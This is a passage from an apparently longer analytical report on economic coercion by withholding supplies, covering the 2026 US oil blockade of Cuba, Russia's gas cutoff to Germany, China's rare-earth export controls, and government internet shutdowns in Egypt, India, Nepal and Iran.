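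This threat lost its legal basis after three weeks, when the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February that the statute behind it gave the president no power to impose tariffs. Trump withdrew the tariff scheme the same day but kept the national emergency (CiberCuba, *Trump eliminates tariffs against countries supplying oil to Cuba*, 2026). No tariff had taken effect under the scheme by then (White & Case, *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following supreme court decision*). Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said that the ruling had removed the threat and that her government was considering new shipments (Belly of the Beast, *SCOTUS Tariff Decision Could Puncture Trump's Oil Blockade*). Yet Rahn's *Cuba's power grid 'critical' as US blocks fuel shipments* (2026) reported in mid-May that neither Mexico nor Venezuela had sent any fuel since the January order.

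The clearest sign of successful coercion is therefore Mexico's conduct, not Cuba's. Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States and earns little from Cuba. It could comply simply by not sending a ship, and Washington still had other ways to punish it after the court ruled. Cuba's trouble paying for oil may also have influenced Mexico.

One large cargo got through in spring, when a Russian tanker brought about 700,000 barrels of crude to the port of Matanzas, enough to replace some twelve days of normal imports. In Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Pressure on Cuba Continues Despite Arrival of Russian Oil Tanker*, William LeoGrande, a specialist on relations between the two countries, suggested that Washington let it pass because the administration may have begun to fear that an economic collapse would set off mass migration to the United States. A government that would be seriously harmed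 by its target's collapse has to limit the pressure it applies.

Washington replaced the tariff threat with sanctions and interceptions at sea. On 1 May Trump authorised penalties on foreign companies and banks that assist the Cuban government. Among the first targets was GAESA, a military-run conglomerate that may control 40% to 70% of the economy, according to an estimate cited in Debevoise's *Trump Administration Significantly Expands Cuba Sanctions* (2026). In September the Coast Guard boarded a container ship carrying fuel to the island, according to DeCamp's *US Coast Guard Says It Intercepted Ship Carrying Fuel To Cuba* (2026). By October American forces had stopped 90 shipments of biodiesel worth a total of $3 million (CBS News' *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba* (2026)). The average shipment was worth about $33,000, so Washington was now intercepting very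 small consignments. On 5 November the Treasury added two ships, six companies and two Cubans to its sanctions list and made four more sectors of the economy subject to sanctions, according to The Rio Times' *US Sanctions Cuban Oil Shippers, Two Ships* (2026).

### Living without fuel

Cuba's national grid collapsed on 16 March and again on 21 March 2026. *Trump's blockade of Cuba has created an upside-down world* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that it had failed six times that year by early August. The energy minister said in May that the country had "absolutely no diesel". At the time, many districts of Havana had no power for 20 hours a day.

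The shortage has not eased. Cubadebate's *Unión Eléctrica estima 1806 MW de afectación para la máxima demanda* (2026) reports that the state electricity company expected to have 1,024 megawatts available for the evening peak on 8 December, against a demand of 2,800, and to cut off 1,806 megawatts, nearly two-thirds of demand. The blockade is only one cause, since blackouts had been getting worse for five years as old power stations failed, and shortfalls of more than 1,500 megawatts were already common in 2025.

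Power cuts also cut off the water, because the pumps stop. Food rots, flights are cancelled and tourism, Cuba's main industry, has come to a standstill. More than 100,000 people are waiting for surgery and 3.5 million face water shortages, according to YAC News' *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026). Claims about deaths need the same caution as in Iraq. The Cuban journalist Liz Oliva Fernández told Democracy Now! that infant mortality had risen from 4 per 1,000 in 2018 to 10, and blamed sanctions. Nearly all of that rise must have come before the blockade, because she gave the figure less than three months after it began.

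Cubans have found only small-scale substitutes. Rodriguez describes families who cook over wood fires, charge fans and lamps whenever they can, and run a generator for a few hours a day. Some have solar panels that relatives abroad sent them. The country has also built solar parks with Chinese equipment, but without large batteries these can't help meet peak demand in the evening. A rooftop panel can run a fan but not a hospital or a city's water supply. Cuba also lacked the money to outbid others for fuel from elsewhere, as Europe did when Russia withheld gas.

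### What Washington demanded and what Havana gave

Washington's demands have been vague and have grown. Under the January order, Trump "may" relax the measures if Cuba takes "significant steps" and aligns "sufficiently" with the United States on security and foreign policy. Cuban officials cannot know when they have done enough, and the order does not guarantee relief even then. LeoGrande thought the Americans seemed at first to want an economic deal. After Havana said it would discuss almost anything except who governs Cuba, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that the leadership had to change. A US statement in NTD's *US Hits Cuban Military Regime With Sanctions* gave the condition as "all necessary political and economic reforms". By October, Washington would accept no agreement unless President Miguel Díaz-Canel left power, according to Vasquez (2026), in *U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over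 Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition, Reports The Atlantic*.

| Issue | Havana's response |
|---|---|
| Talks | Met American officials, including the CIA director in May, but denied holding formal negotiations |
| Prisoners | Released some |
| Private investment | Passed free-market reforms by the end of June |
| Privatising the energy sector, in return for fuel and aid | Refused |
| $100 million in aid, delivered through the Catholic Church and other independent groups | Refused or stalled, according to the State Department |
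| Removing Díaz-Canel | Refused |
| Changing the political system | Refused to negotiate about it |

Havana made the concessions it could without risking its hold on power. This fits the wider record of sanctions, in which small demands succeed more often than large ones. But the concessions brought no relief. On 30 June, Cuba's foreign minister complained that talks were at a standstill despite the reforms (ABC News, *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill* (2026)). In August, the Cuban ambassador to the UN asked why Washington kept adding sanctions that obstructed the economic opening it had demanded (AP, *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy* (2026)).

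Critics of the Cuban government doubt that it ever meant to open up. Sardi wrote in September, in *EEUU desmiente a La Habana y confirma conversaciones abiertas*, that the government would not yield on any economic opening or anything else that endangered its control, and that Washington considered the talks still open. Perhaps the reforms were too limited to deserve a reward, but the new sanctions gave Havana little assurance that further concessions would bring relief. Díaz-Canel had said in June that Cuba could not negotiate under pressure, least of all about its political system (Hernandez, 2026, *Díaz-Canel Emphasizes Open Communication Channels with the U.S., but Stresses Equal Terms*).

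### Protest, departure and the leadership

On 13 May hundreds of people on the outskirts of Havana blocked roads with burning rubbish, banged pots and shouted "Turn on the lights!" Neighbourhood protests continued over the summer, often after blackouts of more than 48 hours. But people protesting about blackouts do not necessarily want what Washington wants. The Cuban government can calm them for a night by restoring power to their district, and some may blame the United States for the blackouts.

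Protest is also dangerous and hard to organise. After demonstrations across the island in July 2021, Cuban courts imprisoned hundreds of people. *Trump's Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo* (Averre, 2026) contrasts Cuba with Venezuela, where opposition parties could still organise and contest elections despite repression. Cuba's Communist Party has spent almost seven decades removing such opportunities.

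Many Cubans have left instead. Vasquez puts the number at nearly 2 million since 2020, about a fifth of the population, and most of them left before the blockade. Their departure helps the government, because discontented people who emigrate cannot join a protest at home, and the money and solar panels they send back help their families endure.

The pressure may have had more effect on Cuba's leaders. Jimenez (2026), in *Failed Plan to Remove Díaz-Canel Due to Internal Castro Regime Divisions*, relays a Spanish correspondent's account of a deal to remove the president that involved relatives of the former leader Raúl Castro. The correspondent said the deal nearly went ahead before opponents inside the ruling group stopped it. This is one journalist's version, and Havana has every reason to deny it. If it is true, the blockade came closest to succeeding by dividing the people in power, which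 seems to be part of Washington's plan. Sebastián Arcos, who directs a Cuban studies institute in Florida, told Averre that Washington's approach was to "intimidate and strangulate" to open cracks in the regime.

The same leadership was still in place in early December. After the November sanctions Díaz-Canel wrote, "They will not bend us!" Rubio spoke in August of transforming Cuba by 2028, and Trump now says that something will probably happen within two years, while the two governments dispute whether real talks are under way (Mendoza (2026), in *Trump Sees Change in Cuba Within Two Years*). The case isn't over, but if Havana does give way, it will be hard to credit the blockade alone, because Trump has also talked of having American warships stop just off the Cuban coast until its leaders surrender. Pape would probably not count that outcome as a success for sanctions.

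### Who was able to comply

Both embargoes hurt people whom the sender could reach only through their own government. Saddam's officials handed out the rations, and the Cuban state decides which districts get electricity, so each government could supply its soldiers and supporters first and leave others to bear the loss. Washington has tried to get round this in Cuba. It wanted the Church to distribute aid and private owners to run the energy sector, and it has cleared American companies to sell oil to Cuba's private businesses, according to Belly of the Beast. Each step would give Cubans a source of supplies that their government doesn't control, which may be why Havana resisted the first two.

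The demands also grew in both cases. Iraq could give up weapons and Cuba could admit private investors while their rulers stayed in office, but the United States came to want those rulers gone. Leaders who expect to lose power, and perhaps their freedom or their lives, will put up with an enormous loss if most of it falls on other people.

Ordinary people could not make the concessions that might have ended the embargoes, since hungry Iraqis could not surrender a weapons programme and Cubans living through blackouts cannot dismiss their president. They could protest, leave or endure the shortages. In October Rubio publicly urged Cubans who wanted change to work with the CIA, an appeal that Havana mocked (IBTimes UK's *Cuba Mocks US 'Desperation'* (2026)). Any Cuban who agreed would have risked prison without getting the electricity back.

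The two embargoes are therefore good evidence that misery alone does not make a population overthrow its government. They are much weaker evidence about what people would do if whoever imposed the embargo could restore supplies to each household that obeyed. In Iraq and Cuba, only the target governments had anything like that power, through the ration list and the power grid's control room. A company that provides AI through individual accounts could restore service to each person who obeyed from the start.

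## Two supplies withheld: Russian gas and Chinese rare earths

When Russia withheld its gas in 2022, Germany, unlike Cuba, could afford to buy elsewhere, and it did not abandon Ukraine to get Russian gas back. But wealth did not prevent the United States from making concessions to China in October 2025 over rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need in small quantities for products such as the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. Buyers could replace Russian gas much faster than Chinese rare earths, though Russia and China also wanted very different things in return.

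### How Russia cut off Germany

Before the war, Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas and close to a third of all the energy Germans used (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023, *The Power of Substitution*). Russian gas was harder to replace than Russian oil or coal because it came by pipeline. Germany had no terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ships can carry from anywhere.

Russia began withholding gas from Europe before it invaded Ukraine. In the summer of 2021 it delivered nearly 20% less than usual by pipeline, and Gazprom, its gas monopoly, kept the German storage sites it controlled almost empty. The price of gas rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of that year to almost €150 in December. On 31 March 2022, five weeks into the war, Vladimir Putin decreed that foreign buyers must pay in roubles, regardless of the terms of their contracts. Gazprom cut off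 Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. In June Russia reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, its pipeline to Germany under the Baltic Sea, to 40%. The flow later fell to about 20% and stopped on 31 August. On 26 September explosions destroyed both lines of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two lines of Nord Stream 2, a pipeline that had not yet opened.

Russia explicitly demanded payment in roubles, and European officials were reluctant to tell their companies clearly whether to comply. According to Moll and colleagues, Russia's larger aim was to divide Europe. It cut off some countries while offering Germany gas through Nord Stream 2.

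### The forecasts and the winter

In March 2022, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and several colleagues estimated that losing Russian gas would reduce Germany's output by 1% to 3% in the first year, compared with a year without a cutoff. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations estimated a loss of 6% to 12%. The head of an industry-financed institute warned that up to three million more people could become unemployed. The chief executive of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy", and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models.

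These fears influenced policy while the gas was still flowing. The German government decided against an embargo of its own. Many observers also thought Germany gave Ukraine less support and backed weaker sanctions partly because it feared Russia would retaliate by stopping the gas. If they were right, Russia gained more from the threat of stopping the gas than from stopping it. After the gas stopped, the European Union kept its sanctions and continued arming Ukraine, and in January 2023, during the first winter without the gas, Germany agreed to send battle tanks.

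German output grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian supplies equal to 41% of its usual gas consumption for the period, and it put another 10% into storage. Extra gas from other countries, nearly half of it from Norway, covered 33% of usual consumption. Consumption fell by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Mild weather explains less than 13% of the gas savings in 2022.

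Moll and colleagues were judging their own side's forecast, and measured growth is not directly comparable with an estimate of how much a cutoff would reduce output. But the gloomiest forecasts are very hard to defend. A 12% loss would mean that Germany's economy would have grown by about 12% without the cutoff. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that events supported the modest forecast.

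Output figures understate the hardship, however, because they don't show how much less people can buy when imports become more expensive. Germany's spending on gas rose from about 1% of total national spending to about 4% at its peak. Real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since 1950. Europe also had to outbid other buyers for LNG cargoes at extremely high prices, so part of the shortage moved to countries that could not pay as much.

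### How substitution spread

The forecasters disagreed mainly about how easily the economy could do without gas. Moll and colleagues illustrate this with a standard formula:

Y = [α^(1/σ) × G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the country's output, G is gas, and X is everything else that goes into production, such as labour and machinery. The parameter α is the share of gas in total costs, about 1% for Germany. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily producers can replace gas with other inputs. If σ is zero, every product needs a fixed amount of gas, and a country with 20% less gas produces 20% less of everything.

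| Elasticity (σ) | Output lost with 20% less gas | Output lost with 41% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Moll and colleagues stress how sharply the loss falls, from 20% to 2.7%, when substitution is very difficult rather than impossible. They do not calculate the losses for a 41% shortage, so the last column applies their formula to one. By these figures, without new suppliers Germany would have had to save all the gas that Russia stopped sending, and would have fallen into a severe depression even with the same slight ability to substitute.

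Much of the flexibility came from replacing goods made with gas in Germany with goods made abroad. A plant that makes ammonia may have no alternative to gas, but its customers can buy ammonia made elsewhere. BASF cut production at its German site and turned to its plants abroad, including some in the United States, where gas was much cheaper. About 300 products account for some 90% of German industry's gas use, and most of them are widely traded internationally. Imports of plastics and aluminium rose as German production fell.

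This is why the gas shortage did not set off the chain of shortages that industry leaders had predicted, from glass to bottles to medicines. Output in the most energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20%, but in the rest of industry it declined only slightly. Time also helped, since a glassmaker may be able to convert a furnace from gas to oil in a few months, but not overnight.

High prices drove these changes, and the government deliberately preserved the incentive to save gas. If the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would see its annual bill rise from €500 to €2,500. The state would pay the difference between the new price and 12 cents on 80% of the household's past consumption, or €1,040, regardless of how much gas it now used. Each kilowatt-hour it saved would therefore still cut its bill by 25 cents. A price cap of 12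 cents would have reduced that saving to 12 cents. Hassan points out that the modest forecast held only because policy preserved such incentives.

Russia also gave Germany time by cutting supplies in stages and in summer, when demand is about a third of its winter level. Iacoviello notes that gradual pressure can also make a sender look hesitant. Yet a sudden cutoff might not have worked either. Moll and colleagues calculate that if Russian gas had stopped on 1 April 2022, German storage would still have been about 25% full at the end of the following winter, instead of 65%. Their estimate is cautious because they assume that Germans would have used as much gas as they actually did. They accept, though, that prices would probably have risen further or sooner.

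### The disputed embargo of 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain and on 19 September extended the detention. Two days later Japanese companies reported that rare earths had stopped leaving Chinese ports. At the time China produced more than 90% of the world's supply. Japan freed the captain on 25 September, and Chinese customs officers began clearing some shipments a few days later, according to Wang, Cook and Teixeira's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) puts the whole stoppage at nearly two months.

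China never announced an embargo, and its premier, Wen Jiabao, said that it had not obstructed the trade and would not. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) describes a survey that Japan's trade ministry carried out that autumn. All 31 respondents that dealt in rare earths reported trouble importing them, and 45% said their goods had got stuck in the customs area. Sceptics reply that in July, two months before the collision, Beijing had already cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. Ifri, a French research institute, noted at the time that exporters had nearly used up the year's quota. Some scholars also find no sign of a ban in Japan's import figures.

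Wang and colleagues answer that traders had not expected the quota to run out before late October. They add that monthly figures can hide a stoppage that began in the last third of September, especially when the figures combine cheap metals with valuable ones. A quota is also unlikely to have caused so many new customs problems at once. China probably did hold back shipments, through informal instructions that it could deny.

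It is less clear that the stoppage led Japan to free the captain. Four days is very little time for a factory to run short of rare earths, and China had also suspended ministerial contacts and detained four Japanese citizens. At most, Japan gave way because it feared a longer stoppage. It conceded nothing on the ownership of the islands, and in 2012 its government effectively nationalised them.

Japan then began reducing its dependence. By 3 October its officials were discussing new mines with Mongolia, and within months they were exploring projects in Australia, Indonesia and California. Glassmakers found that zirconium could replace cerium in some polishing powders. Japan bought 82% of its rare earths directly from China in 2010 and a smaller share by 2012, according to Ifri (2012). On Vekasi's scale of supplier variety, where 0 means a single source, Japan's score rose from about 0.2 before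 the dispute to about 0.6. The United States, which faced the same quotas but no political pressure, scored only about 0.4 in 2013 and 2014. Vekasi infers that the coercion, more than the cost, made Japan look for other suppliers.

### The controls of 2025

In April 2025, China responded openly to American tariffs by requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for high-performance magnets. The rule covered buyers everywhere, so it hurt companies that had nothing to do with the tariffs. Some manufacturers held only about a week's stock of magnets. Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan, and carmakers in India reduced output, according to *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026).

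On 9 October Beijing announced much wider controls, which added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. From 1 December, foreign companies would also have needed Chinese approval to export magnets made outside China if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the magnets' value or if the makers had used Chinese technology. Beijing intended to refuse most licences for military users. Evenett cites one assessment that an American company might have needed China's permission to send a processor from its American factory to an American laboratory. Washington threatened an additional 100% tariff.

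Three weeks later, on 30 October, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce when they met near Busan in South Korea. China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year and to issue more general licences. In return, the United States postponed for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, adding thousands of Chinese firms. The truce also covered tariffs, port fees and farm purchases.

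Washington had therefore made a real but small and temporary concession. China had put aside controls that had never taken effect. Its April licensing rules remained in force, and they had already shown what a wider cutoff might do.

Evenett compared China's exports in the months after the truce, from November 2025 to April 2026, with the same months of the four previous years. Magnet exports worldwide were about a quarter above their average, but those to the United States were 9% below it. American buyers received no yttrium metal, after at least 1,000 kilograms in each of the earlier periods. Evenett suggests that this may be delayed punishment for the trade war. The evidence is inconclusive, since weak demand could also reduce shipments, and the figures leave out rare-earth oxides and compounds. If Beijing did hold back supplies deliberately, Washington has less reason to trust its next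 promise.

China's suspension of its new rare earth controls was due to lapse on 10 November 2026, but the commerce ministry extended it the day before, by only two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in September that such an extension would give both sides more time to negotiate. The two countries have proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts but have not settled the details (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without resolving their disputes over AI chips and export controls, and they expect to meet again in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

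The table shows where the main controls stood in early December, based on Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

| Announced | Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
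| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, some processing technology and foreign-made goods with Chinese content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Such short extensions help a sender keep its leverage, because every few weeks Washington has a new reason not to provoke Beijing. But the extensions also leave China exposed, because the United States can raise tariffs again if the talks fail.

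### Why Washington bargained

A carmaker with a week's supply of magnets cannot wait for a new industry to develop outside China. Heavy rare earths in particular require costly plants and specialised skills. Gas has many producers, and tankers already at sea can divert to a buyer who pays more. Germany also had storage sites that could hold about a quarter of its annual consumption. The earlier example of a loss that halves every four weeks therefore fits Germany better than the carmakers.

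Germany's conduct is good evidence that substitutes matter. It was cautious in the spring of 2022, when its leaders believed they could not replace Russian gas, and bolder the following winter, when they had largely replaced it. Russia's aims had not changed much in between, but other things had, including the course of the war, so substitution cannot fully explain Germany's shift.

The size of the demand mattered too. Postponing an export rule for a year is a much smaller concession than abandoning a country under invasion. The 2010 dispute lets us compare a small demand with a large one while the supply stays the same. China's near-monopoly on rare earths may have helped to free one fishing captain, but it was not enough to win the islands.

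Washington and Beijing also had something to trade. Each could do the other serious economic harm, and each had a new measure it could shelve without losing face. European sanctions on Russia were a response to a war, which left much less room for a small exchange. The United States and China both made concessions, so their deal is weaker evidence of coercion than a one-sided surrender would have been.

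China could also offer relief at once by suspending rules that had not yet taken effect. Russia offered Germany relief through Nord Stream 2, but Germans had good reason to doubt that the gas would keep coming. Gazprom had run down Germany's gas storage in 2021 and then tried to change the terms of payment. After the explosions in September 2022, three of the four Nord Stream lines could not have carried gas even if Germany had given in.

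### What each cutoff did to the next

Russia can hardly repeat its threat against Germany, because by September 2022 Germany was importing no gas from Russia. Over the following winter, Europe increased its capacity to import LNG by 20%.

China's leverage has worn away much more slowly. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* that its 2010 restrictions set off a worldwide surge of innovation. The restrictions also helped push up prices, which gave mining companies and manufacturers elsewhere a strong reason to invest. Cerium rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to Human Progress' *China’s Rare Earths Aren’t as Rare as You Think*. After China's 2025 controls, carmakers doubled or tripled their orders from a German magnet producer.

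Yet fifteen years after the dispute with Japan, China still mined 70% of the world's rare earths and processed 90% of them. Wang and colleagues argue that new producers, which have to compete with established Chinese ones, will not survive without persistent government support. The October 2025 controls would have made competing even harder by restricting the transfer of technology for refining rare earths and making magnets. Japan's efforts after 2010 did not keep Suzuki's production line running. The United States, which had the same warning and did less about it, supplied about 3% of the world market for the main type of rare-earth magnet in 2024.

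## Governments that shut off the internet at home

Governments have cut their own citizens off from the internet many hundreds of times, and these shutdowns are the largest record of a digital service being withheld from whole populations. The internet reaches people directly, whereas gas and rare earths reach most people through power stations and factories. A government also has advantages at home that Washington lacks in Cuba, because it commands the police and can give orders to the phone companies.

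### How a government shuts off the internet

The bluntest method is to withdraw routes. Networks announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and if a country's networks stop announcing theirs, the rest of the internet cannot reach them. Iran did this in November 2019, according to *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* by IODA, a project that monitors internet outages worldwide. IODA calls the method "blunt force" because nobody on an affected network can connect.

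Blocking only mobile data does less damage than cutting off all internet access. During the protests of September 2022, Iran shut down mobile networks at night for about two weeks, about 100 hours in all, but left fixed lines working. Governments can also limit a shutdown to a very small area. In July 2026, India's home ministry suspended mobile internet within 1.5 kilometres of a student protest in central Delhi for a little over two days, according to Azim in *Cost of Access*.

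A government can also slow traffic until the connection is useless. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) report in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* that Togo did this after protests against a new constitution, from nine in the morning until midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025.

Whitelisting is more selective: filters block everything except approved sites or users, while the routes stay in place. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large amount of web traffic, saw this pattern in Iran, where most of the country's addresses remained visible to the rest of the world but sent almost no traffic.

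### What the annual count measures

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, keeps the best-known count of internet shutdowns with a coalition of partner groups. It recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Its researchers combine traffic measurements with news reports, official orders and first-hand accounts. They include a disruption only if it lasted more than an hour and they can attribute it to a deliberate act. The 2025 total includes 94 blocks on messaging and social media platforms in 40 countries.

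The researchers generally count one decision as one shutdown. Iraq cut off the internet nationwide 36 times during school exams in 2025, and another 16 times in its Kurdish region only, but these count as six shutdowns, one for each exam period. A platform block that lasts for years counts once in each year. A two-hour blackout and a two-month blackout each count as one, so the total is a poor measure of how much access people lost.

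Access Now's count is also too low. India's 65 shutdowns are relatively easy to find because the law requires officials to publish their orders. Myanmar's army doesn't publish its orders, and Access Now thinks its data is missing hundreds of local shutdowns there since the 2021 coup, even though Myanmar led the 2025 list with 95. Access Now has so far listed 17 domestic shutdowns by the Russian authorities, although reports suggest hundreds or even thousands of disruptions since May 2025.

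Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns. Sixty-four accompanied protests or political instability, 12 accompanied elections and 11 were meant to stop cheating in exams. Some shutdowns belong to more than one of these groups.

### Preventing action and compelling obedience

Few of these cases are coercive, and exam shutdowns are the simplest illustration of why. With the network down, candidates cannot receive answers on their phones even if they want to. This is what Schelling calls brute force. A blackout during a demonstration often works the same way, by stopping people from sending each other a time and place to meet.

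To compel obedience with a shutdown, a government has to tell people what they must do to end it. It can hardly do that without admitting that it caused the shutdown, and Rosson and Anthonio found that officials publicly acknowledged only 33% of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025.

When governments did attach demands, they often made them of companies. In January 2025 TikTok went offline in the United States for 14 hours under a national security law. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while urging TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell to an American buyer. A year after the shutdown, TikTok agreed to a joint venture with American firms. ByteDance was able to meet the demand and faced the permanent loss of a large market if it didn't. TikTok's users lost the app only briefly and took no part in the negotiations.

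### Whether a blackout stops protest

Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt may have made its position worse by shutting down the internet and mobile phones across the country early on 28 January 2011, after three days of unrest. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) compares that day with 25 January, the first day of protest, drawing on dozens of emails that organisers had sent beforehand. Until the blackout, protesters in Cairo had stayed in and around Tahrir Square. On the 28th, protests broke out all over the city. By six that evening the army had to replace the overwhelmed police, and Mubarak lost power two weeks later.

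Slee (2011), who reviewed an early version of this research, reports that Hassanpour identified eight separate protests in different parts of Cairo, where there had been one before the blackout. Hassanpour suggested that the blackout angered people who had kept out of politics, made them talk face to face, and scattered a movement that social media had drawn to a single square.

In the underlying model, people join a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. For example, a woman might be willing to join once a third of her contacts have (the numbers are invented). She is in touch with 30 people online, and three are protesting, so she stays at home. After the blackout she hears only from six neighbours. If the same three protesters are among them, half of her contacts are now protesting, and she joins too. If none of her neighbours is protesting, she has even less reason to join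 than before. The same blackout can therefore reduce protest in one district and increase it in another.

Slee found the argument possible but was not convinced. One difficulty is that 28 January was a Friday, when midday prayers bring crowds together at mosques all over Cairo. The protests had also been growing for three days. Comparing two days in one city cannot separate the effect of the blackout from the effects of Friday prayers and the protests' existing growth.

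India had far more shutdowns, with 349 between 2012 and 2019, according to a tracker that HuffPost India cites. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, analysed protests there statistically and found that shutdowns were associated with increases in violent collective action much more than with increases in peaceful protest. Rydzak argues that peaceful protest depends more on communication, so people who cannot coordinate turn to violence, which needs less planning. Shutdowns sometimes disrupted organised, peaceful protest, but very inconsistently. Where the state itself used violence during a shutdown, peaceful protest tended to increase.

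Part of the link between shutdowns and violence may arise because officials are more likely to shut off the internet where they expect a riot. Still, the results give little support to officials who say that shutdowns keep the peace. *Digital Barricades and Blackouts* (Madapathi, 2024) recounts how Indian farmers won the repeal of three farm laws despite shutdowns.

More recent evidence on what security forces do during blackouts is much less encouraging for protesters. Rosson and Anthonio link 70 shutdowns in 21 countries in 2025 to murder, torture, rape or apparent war crimes. They count any shutdown that overlapped with such abuses in time and place, so the figure cannot show how many abuses the shutdowns made possible. But individual cases suggest how a blackout helps security forces. Tanzania's government cut off the internet nationwide for five days around the October 2025 election,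 while police fired on civilians. Witnesses filmed the killings but could get the footage out only in small batches until the connection returned. In Tamu, a township in Myanmar, an aid worker said people run for underground shelters as soon as their phones lose signal, because they have learned that an air strike may follow. They cannot warn the next village without a signal.

These findings are compatible with the Egyptian case. Dispersed protests overstretched Cairo's police, and the army that replaced them stayed mostly neutral. If soldiers are willing to shoot, dispersed protesters who cannot warn each other or publish pictures are in much greater danger.

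### Nepal's ban on social media

Nepal's government demanded that social media platforms register, and on 4 September 2025 it banned 26 that had not. Mass protests followed, and security forces responded with lethal force. More than 75 people died. The government lifted the ban on 8 September, but the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

Nepal's ban probably determined when the revolt began more than why it happened. It gave people with many different complaints a shared loss on the same day, which they could blame on the same ministers. Protesters quickly turned to corruption and the state of the economy, problems that long predated the ban. Restoring the platforms did not save the prime minister, and by then the deaths had given people another reason to want the government gone. Most of the other governments that blocked platforms that year stayed in power, so a ban on its own rarely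 brings down a government.

The demand was also poorly targeted, because only the companies could register, while much of the loss fell on their users. A Nepali who wanted Facebook back could not meet the demand, but could join a crowd calling for an end to the ban. The ban failed as a way of compelling the companies within four days.

### Iran's long blackouts

Iran has gone much further. In late December 2025 protests broke out over a currency that had lost about 40% of its value since June and food prices that had risen by 72%. They spread to more than 187 cities, and protesters relied heavily on social media and encrypted messages to coordinate, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. On the evening of 8 January 2026 the government cut off the internet for an estimated 92 million people (Prakash (2026), in *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*).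 A second blackout began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted 87 days.

The table combines measurements by IODA and Cloudflare with the account by Rosson and Anthonio.

| Blackout | Occasion | Length | Who or what came back first |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | War with Israel | Four to six days | Approved services, within a day |
| January 2026 | Protests | 19 days | Approved services on the domestic network, after ten days |
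| February to May 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | 87 days | Approved users and businesses |

The two blackouts of 2026 together covered about 106 of the year's first 146 days. By 12 February, human rights monitors had confirmed 7,002 killings in the winter unrest, including members of the security forces, and were investigating 11,730 more deaths. Because the shooting and the January blackout happened together, nobody can say how much each did to clear the streets.

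Neither blackout came with conditions that ordinary people could meet to restore their access. Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on* reports that during the second, a government spokeswoman said access would return to normal "once the shadow of war is gone", which ordinary Iranians could not bring about.

The government was also damaging its own economy. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) cites an estimate that the wartime blackout cost Iran around $40 million a day. That is about 43 cents per person per day, and roughly $3.5 billion over 87 days. The losses were very uneven, since ten million Iranians depend on the digital economy for their living. IranWire relayed an activist's claim that the online retailer Digikala had laid off 2,000 people, though the company did not respond.

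Internet access returned for tens of millions of people in Iran on 26 May, after President Masoud Pezeshkian approved a task force's vote to restore it. Porter (2026) reports in *Internet restored to tens of millions in Iran after three-month blackout* that some hardliners had tried to overturn the vote. Cloudflare found that traffic on the first day still peaked at only 40% of the year's highest level, and that Tehran accounted for more than nine-tenths of web requests. Users told Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, that a month later the connection was slower than before the war and Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach.

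### Getting by without the open internet

Iran could keep the blackout going for three months partly because it has the National Information Network, a domestic system that can work while the government blocks the links abroad. During the war, ordinary users could reach Google Search through it, but only to find content hosted inside the country. In January the authorities had at first taken down the domestic network too, and the Iranian group Project Ainita concluded from this that they had acted in haste.

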